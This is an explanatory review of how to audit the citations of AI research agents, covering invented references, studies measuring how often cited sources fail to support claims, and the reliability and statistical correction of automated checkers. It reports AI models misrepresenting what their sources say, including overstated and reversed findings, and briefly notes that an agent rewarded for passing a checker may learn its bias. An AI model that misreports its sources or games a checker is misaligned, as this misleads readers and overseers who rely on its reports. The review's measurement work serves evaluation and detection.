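Many sources that research agents cite are not in these databases. *Source or It Didn't Happen* (2026), a benchmark for reference checkers, puts blog posts, code repositories and forum threads in a separate class instead of trying to match them. The auditor has to rely on the link and the archive for these sources.

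When a lookup is inconclusive, other clues can help a person decide which references to examine first, though they cannot confirm that a work exists. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) examined 69,557 references from ten models and found that invented ones tended to list fewer authors. References given by at least three models were accurate 95.6% of the time.

### Invented references in published papers

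*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used title matching to check 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. The first search matched 95.1% of the references. A language model then removed non-academic sources and repaired badly extracted titles, which left 1.54% unmatched. A Google Scholar search resolved some of those.

Such a search always fails to find some real references, so the researchers used as a baseline the failure rate from before chatbots became common and attributed only the excess to invention. By August 2025, the excess ranged from 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, a biology preprint server, to 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts preprints in law and the social sciences. Assuming the trends up to August continued, they estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The method cannot establish that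 any particular unmatched reference is invented.

Most affected papers contained only a few unmatched references among many real ones, so a reader who samples the list can easily miss them. The researchers followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references through to journal publication and estimate that 85.3% of the invented references remained. The machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 did reject papers for fabricated references, and *Source or It Didn't Happen* draws on 647 such submissions.

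Invented references are also entering the databases that auditors use. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that exist only because other papers cite them. Their procedure accepts a reference if several papers cite the same title, so an invented one would pass if enough authors copied it. An auditor should look for a record of the work itself, such as the publisher's page.

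### How well software spots fake references

In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,475 real references and 2,967 fake ones. They made 2,500 of the fakes by altering the titles, authors or other details of real references, and collected the other 467 from scholarly manuscripts. A "fake" reference can therefore be one that cites a real paper with the wrong author or year, or one that cites a paper that does not exist.

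The checker extracts each reference's details, looks for a previous verification, and searches the web, then scholarly databases if necessary. A reference passes only if its details match the evidence.

Tests on artificial fakes overstated how well some checkers work. GPT-5.2 caught 91% of those fakes and rejected no real references. On references from manuscripts, it caught 78% of the fakes but rejected 48% of the real ones. The researchers found that general-purpose models did not reliably search even when told to, which may explain some of the errors, though newer models may do better.

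The CiteAudit checker caught 95% of the fake references from manuscripts and wrongly rejected 5% of the real ones. When fakes are rare, most of the references it flags can still be real. In a list of 100 references with three fakes, it would catch about three and wrongly flag about five, so a person should check each flagged reference before deleting it.

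## Checking whether cited sources support the claims

After confirming that a source exists, an auditor reads it and judges whether it supports the claim. Research agents usually link to working pages on the right subject, but in the tests described below, roughly a fifth to two-thirds of the citations from commercial systems did not support the claims attached to them.

A checker should judge each claim separately, because a good overall impression can hide errors. In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) had models give a report a single score for each quality being measured. The scores agreed with human judgments less than 60% of the time. Once a model had judged a report to be good, it rarely looked at the details.

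### Comparing a claim with its source

The checker first fetches the cited page and extracts its text, including tables and footnotes. Software often fails at this step. Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Verified Misguidance*, collected the citations ten AI models gave when answering 11,200 questions and could retrieve only 58% of the cited pages. About a quarter of the failures were PDFs and other documents that their program could not read. Many PDFs are research papers or official reports, so an auditor who excludes them loses some of the best sources.

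The checker then looks for the passage relevant to the claim. It can search for names and numbers first, then for passages with a similar meaning, since the source may phrase the point differently. It also needs the surrounding text. In the Port Alder report, for example, the words "top floor" might appear only in the heading of the table containing the 2 °C figure.

Sometimes a cited page doesn't state a number but gives the figures needed to calculate it. In one answer that Seo and colleagues collected, GPT-5 wrote that about 99.4% of people infected with Covid-19 did not die, and cited a page from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The researchers searched the page for "99.4%", found nothing and classed the claim as fabricated. But the page gives estimates of 146.6 million infections and 921,000 deaths, which means about 99.4% survived. A checker should try simple arithmetic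 before deciding that a source lacks a figure. If the arithmetic produces the figure, the verdict should note that the agent calculated it.

With the passage in hand, the checker compares it with the claim on several points:

- **Numbers.** The value and unit should match, and both texts should be measuring the same thing. A fall of 9 percent in electricity use is different from a fall of 9 percent in the electricity bill.
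- **Dates.** A price from 2019 does not support a claim about prices today.
- **Scope.** The claim should cover the same people, places and conditions as the source, or fewer.
- **Strength.** A source that reports a possible link does not support a claim that one thing causes another.

The checker should judge whether a cited source supports a claim using only that source. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a method for training research agents, instructs its automated checker to ignore outside knowledge and the source's authority. The checker splits the claim into its factual parts and looks for direct support for each. When a claim has several citations, it judges each source separately and then all of them together.

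### Giving a graded verdict

Suppose the council's agent revises its report and cites the heating study it had left out. The table shows how a checker might judge five claims from the new version. The claims and passages are invented.

| Claim in the report | What the cited source contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Fourteen schools took part in the trial. | "The trial included fourteen schools." | Supported |
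| Electricity use fell by 9 percent, and pupils missed fewer days. | The 9 percent figure, but nothing about absences | Partly supported |
| White roofs improve test scores. | "Scores may have improved slightly on the hottest days." | Overstated |
| Schools saved more on cooling than they paid for extra heating. | "Extra heating cost more than the schools saved on cooling." | Contradicted |
| White paint lasts ten years. | Nothing about how long paint lasts | Not found |

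The claim about test scores drops the qualifiers "may", "slightly" and "on the hottest days", so it sounds like an established effect that applies all year. The claim about heating reverses the finding but uses almost the same words as the source. A program that measured word overlap would rate it highly, so the checker has to work out which cost was larger.

Many tests reduce these verdicts to pass or fail, and the result can change a great deal depending on which verdicts count as failures. Seo and colleagues used a five-level scale and found that 61.2% of citations supported the claim, 7.1% supported only a weaker or narrower version, and 1.1% contradicted it. Their failure rate of 30.6% excludes the overstated and contradicted claims, on the grounds that a reader who opens the source can still find the claim there in some form. If they had counted everything short of full support as a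 failure, the rate would have been 38.8%.

Leaving out contradicted claims seems wrong when readers skip the sources. A council that reads the claim about heating will believe the opposite of what the study found, which is worse than believing something the study never addressed.

The line between supported and unsupported matters even more when many citations are partly supported. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, examined 3,342 real citations from the model DeepSeek-V4. An automated checker judged 41.2% supported, 45.8% partly supported and 13.1% unsupported. The unsupported-citation rate is therefore 13% if partial support counts as support, and 59% if it doesn't. The checker read only each paper's title and abstract, so the full text may well support some of the partly supported claims. An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by publishing the count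 for each verdict and stating how much of each source the checker read.

### Support in reports from 14 models

Hailey Onweller and colleagues at the consulting firm PwC ran a pass-or-fail version of the test in *Cited but Not Verified*, published in May 2026. They gave 14 models a web search tool and 130 research questions from two existing benchmarks. A program extracted each claim with its citation and fetched the cited page. It then recorded whether the link worked, whether the page was on the same topic as the claim, and whether it supported the facts in the claim.

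Automated checkers made the last two judgments. A claim failed the support check if the page contradicted or did not mention it, or if the checker was uncertain. The researchers reviewed 50 to 100 of the checker's judgments by hand to calibrate it.

| Model | Link works | Relevant page | Facts supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
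| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
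| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but only 39% to 77% of citations supported the facts they were cited for. Checking only that links work and pages are relevant therefore catches few of the problems. The three open models, Pixtral Large, Llama 4 Maverick and OSS-120B, produced a cited report for only 17% to 40% of questions, so their support figures are based on few reports.

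It is unclear how many questions each model answered. The paper gives the share of questions for which each model produced valid citations, but some of these shares, such as 83.3%, 93.3% and 16.7%, are impossible with 130 questions. All of the published shares fit 30 questions per model, or a multiple of 30. The number of claims is still large for some models (1,272 for GPT-5 Mini), but claims from the same report tend to share strengths and faults, so a small set of questions makes the ranking less certain.

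The companies have since released newer models, so the percentages do not describe their current products. But newer models do not necessarily support their claims better. In this test, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 23 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.5, and GPT-5.4 scored 11 points below GPT-5.2.

*DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) tested two later models on scientific questions and scored their citation faithfulness at 0.42 for GPT-5.5 Thinking and 0.53 for Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking. CRAG+CiteFix, a specialized system, did better on citations, but the two general models gave more relevant answers. Because the measure and questions differ from those used for the models in the table, these scores do not show whether support has improved, but they suggest that later models still have the problem.

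### Whether more searching weakens support

Onweller and colleagues also varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as searches and page fetches, that an agent could make. They tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 at seven limits from 2 to 150.

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4, facts supported | Claude Opus 4.6, facts supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
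| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Link and relevance scores stayed above 92% throughout. The researchers conclude that too much information makes it harder for a model to write accurately about its sources. They report that support fell by about 42% on average, based on a 62-point fall for GPT-5.4 and a 22-point fall for Claude Opus 4.6. Relative to their starting scores, GPT-5.4 lost 79% and Claude Opus 4.6 lost 28%. Because the two models differ this much, their average is weak evidence of how a third would perform.

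The paper does not give the number of citations behind each percentage, so the samples may be small. GPT-5.4's first score of 78.6% could come from as few as 14 citations, of which 11 passed, and the true rate could then plausibly lie anywhere between about 52% and 92%. Claude Opus 4.6's first score, exactly 80%, could come from as few as five.

GPT-5.4's later scores are based on more evidence. At 150 tool calls, 99.2% of its links worked, which requires at least 118 citations. Similar reasoning gives at least 96 citations at 10 tool calls. Chance alone is therefore unlikely to explain the fall from 45.9% to 16.7% between these two settings, although the result may depend heavily on a few reports. Claude Opus 4.6's scores fall less and its citation counts may be lower, but its scores decline almost steadily, which chance alone would seldom produce.

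Even if the fall in scores is real, it could come partly from how the researchers measured support, possibly from how they matched citations to claims. Their rule assigns a closing citation to all the uncited sentences before it. If agents that search more also write longer passages between citations, the rule will match more sentences to citations that weren't meant to support them, and many of these pairs will fail.

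Another possible cause is how much of each page the checker read. The relevance checker received only the first 5,000 characters, or roughly 800 words. The paper does not say how much the support checker received. If the same limit applied, the support checker would have failed any claim whose evidence appeared further down the page. Deeper searches may lead agents to longer documents, in which case the limit would make support appear to fall even if the agents reported their sources just as accurately.

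The main comparison also fits poorly with the depth test. The commercial models made between 73 and 211 tool calls in the main comparison. If that is the number per question, GPT-5.4 supported 47.7% of its claims at a depth where it scored no more than 37.2% in the depth test. Different questions or instructions might explain the gap, but then search depth would not be the only thing affecting the scores.

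The researchers could settle much of this by rescoring the same reports, giving the checker complete pages and matching each citation only to the sentence where it appears. If support still fell, the matching rule and the page limit could not fully explain the drop.

The larger dataset from Seo and colleagues shows the opposite trend, with the failure rate falling from 33.7% in answers with one to five citations to 28.2% in answers with 20 or more. They matched each citation to no more than two sentences and kept up to 50,000 characters of each page, so the two measurement problems above should affect their results less.

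However, this comparison counted citations, not searches, and combined ten models that cite at very different rates. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 12.7 citations per answer with a failure rate of 13%, while GPT-5 averaged 5.8 with a failure rate of 42%. The lower failure rate in heavily cited answers may therefore partly reflect which models wrote them. Of two Perplexity models, the one that cited more also failed more often.

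In one test, GPT-5.4's cited sources supported its claims less well as it searched more, and there is weaker evidence of the same pattern for Claude Opus 4.6. These results do not establish that long searches generally weaken support, and a report with many citations is not necessarily less reliable than one with few.

### Checking claims against every listed source

A checker has to compare a claim with all the listed sources to tell whether the agent cited the wrong page or listed no source that supports the claim. In *DeepTRACE*, Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues did this for nine public search and research systems in August 2025, using 303 questions. Some questions came from experts in fields such as medicine and meteorology, and others came from a website about public debates.

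Their method splits an answer into statements and builds two grids, each with a row for every statement and a column for every source. One grid marks which sources each statement cites. The other marks which sources an automated checker found to support it. Comparing the grids gives two measures:

- Citation accuracy is the number of citations that support their statements, divided by the number of all citations.
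- Citation thoroughness is the same number of supporting citations, divided by the number of all places in the grid where a source supports a statement.

In the paper's example, an answer has seven citations, four of which support their statements, so citation accuracy is 4/7, or 57%. There are ten cases in which a source supports a statement, but the answer cites only four of them, so thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

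Checking every statement against every source takes many more comparisons than checking only the cited pairs. GPT-5's deep-research mode produced an average of 142 statements and 18 sources per answer, which means about 2,600 comparisons instead of about 200.

| System | Average number of sources | Citation accuracy | Citation thoroughness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Deep Research | 18.3 | 79.1% | 87.5% |
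| You.com Deep Research | 57.2 | 72.3% | 83.5% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 3.6 | 62.1% | 13.2% |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 7.7 | 58.0% | 9.1% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 33.2 | 50.3% | 27.1% |
| You.com ARI | 198.6 | 39.3% | 96.8% |
| GPT-5 web search | 13.5 | 31.4% | 17.9% |

The researchers give 40–80% as the overall range for citation accuracy. GPT-5's ordinary web search falls below that range, though it is not a deep-research mode. For Gemini, the paper's text gives 40.3% but its table gives 50.3%. Companies have changed these products since 2025, so the figures are useful mainly for comparing patterns.

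The number of sources did not predict accuracy. You.com's ARI listed almost 200 sources per answer and cited nearly all the available support, but most of its citations were wrong. GPT-5's deep-research mode listed more sources than its search mode and was far more accurate. This is further reason to doubt that more research always worsens support.

Narayanan Venkit and colleagues also report the share of relevant statements that no listed source supports, which ranges from 12.5% for GPT-5 Deep Research to 97.5% for Perplexity Deep Research. These figures may be unreliable because, for three of the seven systems, the share of statements that are relevant to the question and the share that are unsupported add up to exactly 100%. The definitions don't require this total, so it suggests an error in the calculation or the table.

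Perplexity's 97.5% share of unsupported relevant statements is also hard to reconcile with its citation accuracy of 58%. Its answers averaged about six citations, so about three or four per answer would have supported their statements. But if 97.5% of relevant statements had no support, each answer had, on average, less than one relevant statement with any. Both figures could be right only if almost all the accurate citations belonged to statements that the checker considered irrelevant.

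Errors by the automated checker affect all of these results. In *DeepTRACE*, the checker's verdicts correlated with human labels at 0.62. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026), eight checkers scored between 0.65 and 0.75 at judging whether a source supports a claim, where 1 is perfect.

### How much of each source the writing model sees

An agent may cite a good page but misreport it because the model writing the report was given only a small part of that page. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested this with a small model that runs on a laptop. Its 63 tasks were built from machine-learning papers published in 2025. Each paper's title and abstract served as the research question, and the papers in its reference list were the evidence a good answer should cite.

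The model wrote each report after receiving the first 400, 800, 1,200 or 1,500 characters of every source. The sources came from a search in one set of runs and from the reference list in the other. An automated checker measured the share of cited claims that their sources supported.

Support rose from 45% at 400 characters to 58% at 1,500 with sources from the search, and from 37% to 58% with papers from the reference list. Most of the increase came between 400 and 800 characters. Support also rose in both cases with a second checker, built on a different model, to 61% and 65%.

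The experiment does not show whether the model benefited from more text or from different text. The first 400 characters of a paper may contain only its title and the start of the abstract, while 1,500 characters may include the main result. Showing the model passages of equal length from different parts of each paper would separate these two effects. Chaganti also used only one small model and had no human labels to test the checkers against.

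However, Chaganti describes an earlier study, WebCiteS, in which replacing selected excerpts with full pages made citations worse. His own experiment stopped at 1,500 characters, or about 250 words, so it does not contradict that result. A sensible design would give the writing model the passage relevant to the claim and enough surrounding text to preserve its qualifiers. For the Port Alder trial, that would include the table heading with the words "top floor".

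This may also help explain the depth test. A model can take in only a limited amount of text, so an agent that gathers more pages may have to shorten each one before writing. In systems that divide the work among several models, the model that writes the report may receive only another model's summary. Support could then fall because that model gets less of each source, even if it handles the text equally well. Neither Chaganti nor Onweller and colleagues tested this explanation.

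An auditor who has the agent's intermediate notes can look for the step where a claim lost its support. For every question, Hirsch and colleagues sample up to ten sentences from each model in a multi-model system, discard those that need no citation, and check the rest against the material that model received. If a searcher's summary omits a detail such as "top floor", a better writing model would not fix the error.

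Chaganti also tried correcting reports after the model had written them. One method deleted unsupported claims, another rewrote them, and a third attached different citations. All three raised support from 44% to between 66% and 69%. But the corrected reports also used less of the relevant evidence, citing between 27% and 30% of the papers on the reference list, down from 39%.

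## How far automated support checks can be trusted

Most of the support rates reported so far came from automated checkers, which sometimes reject good citations or accept bad ones. Both errors change the unsupported-citation rate. Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, gave the same agent outputs to five checkers and got unsupported-citation rates from about 3% to about 18%.

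Four open models in the Gemma 4 and Qwen3.6 families answered scientific questions, both alone and inside two published research agents, OpenScholar and PaperQA2. The 3% comes from the models working alone. Their rates were slightly lower than the agents' under every checker, so the full range slightly overstates the effect of the choice of checker. On any one set of outputs, the highest rate was still three to six times the lowest.

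### Disagreement about what to flag

Three of the checkers judged the same 300 cited sentences. AttrScore is a small model trained to judge citations, and DeBERTa-NLI is a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. GPT-4o is a general-purpose model that OpenAI released in 2024. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

| Checkers compared | Citations each flagged | Flagged by both |
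|---|---|---|
| AttrScore and GPT-4o | 13 and 20 | 5 |
| AttrScore and DeBERTa-NLI | 13 and 53 | 9 |
| GPT-4o and DeBERTa-NLI | 20 and 53 | 11 |

The checkers agreed much more about which citations to accept than about which to flag, partly because they accepted most citations. Some of the disagreement about flags comes from strictness: DeBERTa-NLI flagged nine of the 13 citations that AttrScore flagged, plus 44 others. But AttrScore and GPT-4o flagged similar numbers of citations and only five of the same ones, so they disagree about which citations are bad. The researchers had no human gold labels for these sentences, so the flags alone don't show which checker was right. A majority vote wouldn't settle it either, because most of the checkers may make the same mistake.

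A checker's results also depend on how much text it reads. Goo and colleagues warn that giving it only the start of each passage raises the apparent rate of unsupported citations severalfold. This makes it more plausible that a page limit contributed to the falling scores in the depth test by Onweller and colleagues. Published rates are therefore comparable only if they come from the same checker with the same settings.

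### The example report under two checkers

Goo and colleagues measured the checkers' errors on 208 pairs of claims and passages from SciFact, a collection of scientific claims with human gold labels. AttrScore accepted 90% of the supported claims and flagged 54% of the unsupported ones. GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims but flagged 92% of the unsupported ones.

With these error rates, the two checkers would produce very different results on the example report, in which 80 claims have support and 20 do not. The table shows the average number of flags to expect.

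| | Lenient checker | Strict checker |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims wrongly flagged | 8.0 of 80 | 43.2 of 80 |
| Unsupported claims correctly flagged | 10.8 of 20 | 18.4 of 20 |
| All flags | 18.8 | 61.6 |

The lenient checker catches about 11 of the 20 bad citations and misses nine. It also raises about eight false alarms, which bring its total to about 19 flags, close to the true number of bad citations. The strict checker misses only one or two bad citations, but it flags about 62 claims, and more than two-thirds of those flags are false alarms.

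The strict checker is not necessarily better at telling good citations from bad ones. In the SciFact test, Goo and colleagues found that AttrScore gives a randomly chosen supported claim a higher score than a randomly chosen unsupported one about 88% of the time, compared with 87% for GPT-4o and 90% for DeBERTa-NLI. The checkers mainly differ in how high a score a citation needs to pass, which an auditor can change.

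### Correcting the rate

An auditor who knows a checker's error rates can estimate the true share of citations that are unsupported, *u*, from the share of claims the checker flags, *f*. Let *r* be the share of supported citations that the checker accepts, and let *s*, its catch rate, be the share of unsupported citations that it flags.

The flags consist of correctly flagged unsupported citations and wrongly flagged supported ones, so:

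f = u × s + (1 − u) × (1 − r)

Subtracting (1 − r) from both sides gives:

f − (1 − r) = u × (s − (1 − r))

Dividing then gives the correction:

u = (f − (1 − r)) / (s − (1 − r))

The calculation for the lenient checker is (0.188 − 0.10) / (0.54 − 0.10) = 0.088 / 0.44 = 0.20. For the strict checker, it is (0.616 − 0.54) / (0.92 − 0.54) = 0.076 / 0.38 = 0.20. Both calculations give the correct rate of 20%, although the strict checker flags about three times as many claims as the lenient one.

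Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it whenever a model grades, along with a confidence interval that reflects uncertainty about the error rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) estimates *r* and *s* by running the checker on a separate set of examples with known labels.

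In a single report of 100 claims, chance would typically move the corrected estimate by about 8 percentage points with the lenient checker and 12 with the strict one, even if *r* and *s* are exactly right. Averaging over many reports reduces this error, so the formula is better suited to comparing agents than to judging one report. It estimates how many citations lack support but does not identify which ones.

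The formula divides by a number that shrinks as the checker gets worse at telling good citations from bad ones. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when this number is small. If a checker flags good and bad citations at the same rate, the number is zero and the flags give no information about which citations are bad.

A low flag rate can also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of AI judges of customer-transaction agents, considers a judge that catches only about 20% of defects and raises no false alarms. If it flags 10% of cases, the true defect rate is about 50%. If it flags nothing, there may be few defects, or the judge may have missed them.

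### When error rates do not transfer

The formula works only if the checker makes errors at the same rates on the new report as on the labeled examples. Goo and colleagues' data badly violate this condition. AttrScore flagged about 4% of the agents' 300 citations but had wrongly flagged 10% of the supported claims in SciFact. With these figures, the formula gives an impossible unsupported-citation rate of about −14%. For GPT-4o, it gives about −126%.

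The checkers must therefore have accepted a far larger share of the supported citations in the agents' answers than in SciFact. This may be because agents often stay close to a passage's wording, which makes the match easier to detect. The unsupported citations may also differ in kind. Every unsupported claim in the SciFact test contradicts its passage, whereas Seo and colleagues found contradictions in only about 1% of the citations they examined. The strict checker's 62 flags in the example report are therefore only illustrative, and GPT-4o might flag a different number in a real report.

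This also weakens the researchers' conclusion that most of the rise from 3% to 18% came from strict checkers rejecting good citations. They base that conclusion on DeBERTa-NLI accepting only 25% of the supported claims in SciFact. But a checker that rejected three-quarters of the good citations in the agents' answers would have flagged more than 18% of all citations, unless very few were good. Strict checking may explain part of the rise, but the SciFact error rates are not enough to establish that.

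Auditors can address this by having people label a random sample of the audited agent's citations and measuring *r* and *s* on that sample. When comparing two agents, they should measure *r* and *s* separately for each, because a checker may be more accurate on one agent's writing than on the other's.

### Guaranteeing a catch rate

An auditor may care less about the overall rate than about how many bad citations get through. Goo and colleagues use split conformal prediction to set a checker's threshold so that it catches a chosen share of bad citations. The checker scores each citation by its estimated probability of support, and the auditor flags every citation that scores at or below the threshold. The method uses human gold labels to choose that threshold.

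Suppose an auditor has 99 citations that people have labeled unsupported, and is willing to miss 10% of unsupported citations in future. The auditor runs the checker on all 99, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and uses the 90th lowest as the threshold. In general, with *n* labeled citations and a tolerance of *a*, the threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where *k* is (n + 1) × (1 − a), rounded up. In this example, *k* is 100 × 0.9, or 90.

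If a new unsupported citation comes from the same population as the other 99, its score is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 places when all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest. In places 1 to 90, its score is below the threshold, which is the 90th lowest of the original 99 scores, so the auditor flags it. The probability of catching it is therefore 90%. Ties can only raise this probability, because the auditor also flags scores equal to the threshold.

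The formula uses *n* + 1 because the new citation also counts in the ranking. In tests with only 25 labeled citations, the ordinary 90th percentile caught 85% of new cases, while the corrected rule caught 92%.

The guarantee holds on average across the sets of labeled examples an auditor might collect. With any one set of 99 examples, the threshold may catch from about 84% to 95% of unsupported citations. A threshold that catches 90% would miss about two of the 20 unsupported citations in the example report, but it might miss none in one report and five in the next.

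The proof does not require the checker to be accurate. If it scored citations at random, the threshold would still catch 90% of the bad ones, but it would also flag about 90% of the good ones. The guarantee therefore covers neither false alarms nor the truth of conclusions. On 843 questions about whether a medical study's answer was yes or no, AttrScore's verdicts had almost no relation to the correct answers, which is reasonable for a tool meant to judge support.

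An automated check's reliability depends on new unsupported citations resembling the labeled ones used to set its threshold. Goo and colleagues set their threshold using passages from the same paper that did not support the claim. These were easy to reject, and the threshold caught 90% of similar cases. On the SciFact claims, where the passage was on topic but contradicted the claim, the same threshold caught only 37%. Raising the target to 98% increased this to only 61%.

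*Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) found a similar problem with a related method that removes doubtful claims from answers. When the researchers set the method's threshold using claims written by GPT-4 and then applied it to claims from an open model, accuracy could fall below the promised level.

Goo and colleagues could restore the 90% catch rate by setting a new threshold on the harder SciFact cases, but that threshold would flag about 46% of the agents' citations. The threshold set on easy cases flagged only about 3% of OpenScholar's citations and 6% of PaperQA2's. The SciFact contradictions are probably harder to catch than most real errors, so the share of citations a checker must flag to catch 90% of real errors may lie between these figures. A checker that flags nearly half of a report's citations may leave people with more than they have time to review.

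For a new agent, the researchers recommend labeling at least 200 of its flagged citations and setting the threshold from those. But this sample leaves out the unsupported citations that the checker accepted. Those have the highest scores of all the unsupported citations, so omitting them would make the threshold too low and undermine the guarantee. The auditor should instead label citations drawn at random, which takes more work. If 20% of an agent's citations lack support, people must label about 500 to find 99 unsupported ones, and if only 3% do, they must label about 3,300.

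The software also tries to repair some flagged citations. It looks for another passage that shares words with the claim, runs the same checker on it, and cites that passage instead if it passes. The catch-rate guarantee does not cover this step, because the checker may wrongly accept the replacement. A person should be able to see which citations the software changed.

### Eight checkers with similar scores

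*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* compared eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 624 pairs of claims and citations. All came from one long report on 25 topics, from beekeeping to black holes. The researchers introduced errors into about 60% of the claims, for example by changing a date, reversing cause and effect, or linking to an irrelevant page.

The test scored the models' support checks using F1, which falls when a checker accepts bad citations or rejects good ones. The scores were close together and their confidence intervals all overlapped, although the most expensive model cost 49 times as much as the cheapest. The test therefore did not show that the more expensive models were better checkers.

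Checkers with similar F1 scores can make very different errors. GPT-5.4 mini rejected 18% of the supported citations, while the open model GPT-OSS-120B rejected 47%. The published scores imply that GPT-5.4 mini accepted about 14% of the unsupported citations and GPT-OSS-120B only about 2%. In the example report, GPT-5.4 mini would flag about 32 claims and GPT-OSS-120B about 57. The differences matter more if a developer rewards an agent for passing the check, because the agent may learn the checker's bias.

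The models detected most of the planted errors, from about 86% of the subtlest changes to nearly all negated claims. Their more common mistake was rejecting good citations. These results depend on the labels being right, and the labels came largely from models.

Six models first judged every pair, and a human reviewer then corrected their mistakes and settled disagreements. Two of the six, GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.6, were also among the eight models under test, which may have helped their scores. The reviewer may also have accepted plausible verdicts that a person working from scratch would have questioned. Only 18% of the citations received a supported label, although the researchers had left about 40% of the claims unchanged. More than half of the unchanged claims therefore seem to have received an unsupported label, either because the original report's citations were poor or because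 the labels were too strict.

When several models agree, they may all be making the same mistake. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), model judges agreed with each other more than with the reference labels on all seven datasets that used graded scales. A model that scores well against other models' labels may therefore match human judgment less closely.

Human gold labels can also be wrong. *DeepFact* (2026) tested experts on claims from research reports, using claims whose correct labels were already known. Experts working alone got only 60.8% right. They did better when they reviewed an AI agent's verdicts and reasons, so showing people a model's work can improve labels. One sensible design is to have people label some citations without seeing any verdicts, then compare their labels with those of people who saw the verdicts.

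### Detecting planted errors

Planting errors makes it easier to know what a checker should find. In *Time to REFLECT*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) took reports and work records from research agents and had a model insert one specific fault into each. Two annotators confirmed that the fault was present in the new version and absent from the original. The 472 pairs cover faults in an agent's reasoning, its use of tools and its final report.

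A judge model scored the original and the faulty version separately, and passed if it gave the original a strictly higher score. The best of 14 models passed on 45.7% of the reasoning faults, 54.5% of the tool-use faults and 47.5% of the report faults. The tests closest to a support check were the tool-use tests in which claims were attached to the wrong source or facts appeared in no source. The best model passed 51.9% of those.

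These results are better than a coin toss, because a tie counted as a failure. A judge that scores a long report from 1 to 5 may detect a bad citation and still give both versions a 4. *Time to REFLECT* therefore shows mainly that overall scores are a poor way to find individual errors.

The judges did better when they scored smaller pieces. On report faults, GPT-5.4's success rate rose from 38.0% to 55.3%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 32.5% to 56.9%. This fits the weak results that *LiveResearchBench* got from overall scores. Some faults, such as a gradual drift away from the question, are still easier to see in the whole text.

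### A checker for legal claims

*GANDR* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that answers legal questions and has a built-in checker. After another part of the system drafts an answer, the checker splits it into claims and compares each with its cited passage. The checker receives the question, the passages and the draft, but not the reasoning behind it, so that it is in the same position as a human reader.

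Two law-trained annotators, who could not see the checker's verdicts, judged 148 claims, and the researchers tested the checker against the 131 on which the annotators agreed. Of the claims the checker flagged, 80% had a problem, and it flagged 88% of the claims that had one. It was much worse at identifying the type of problem, and its label (supported, partly supported, unsupported or miscited) matched the annotators' only 45.8% of the time.

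The 88% catch rate probably overstates how well the checker would do in normal use. The researchers drew equal numbers of claims from each of the checker's four verdicts, so the checker had flagged about three-quarters of the sample. The published figures imply that it passed 35 of the 131 claims and that annotators found problems with 11 of those. If it passed 80 of the 100 claims in a report, the same error rates would mean problems in about 25 of the passed claims and 16 of the 20 flagged ones. It would then have caught about 39% of the claims with problems.

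That estimate rests on only 35 passed claims, so the real figure could be quite different. But to measure a checker's catch rate, an auditor must sample randomly from all claims or give more weight to the passed ones. Qian and colleagues do point out other limits. The annotators were collaborators on the project, and they saw only the claims the checker had extracted, so the test could not reveal claims the checker had left out.

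The checker's verdicts were also a poor basis for automatic rewriting. The final system releases a draft once it has the right structure, even if the checker flags some of its claims. When the researchers required at least 95% of the claims to pass, most drafts went through repeated rewrites, and the share of answers that had the right conclusion and cited only passages the system had retrieved fell from 70.8% to 48.1%. This is a good reason to show flagged claims to the reader instead of having software rewrite them until they pass.

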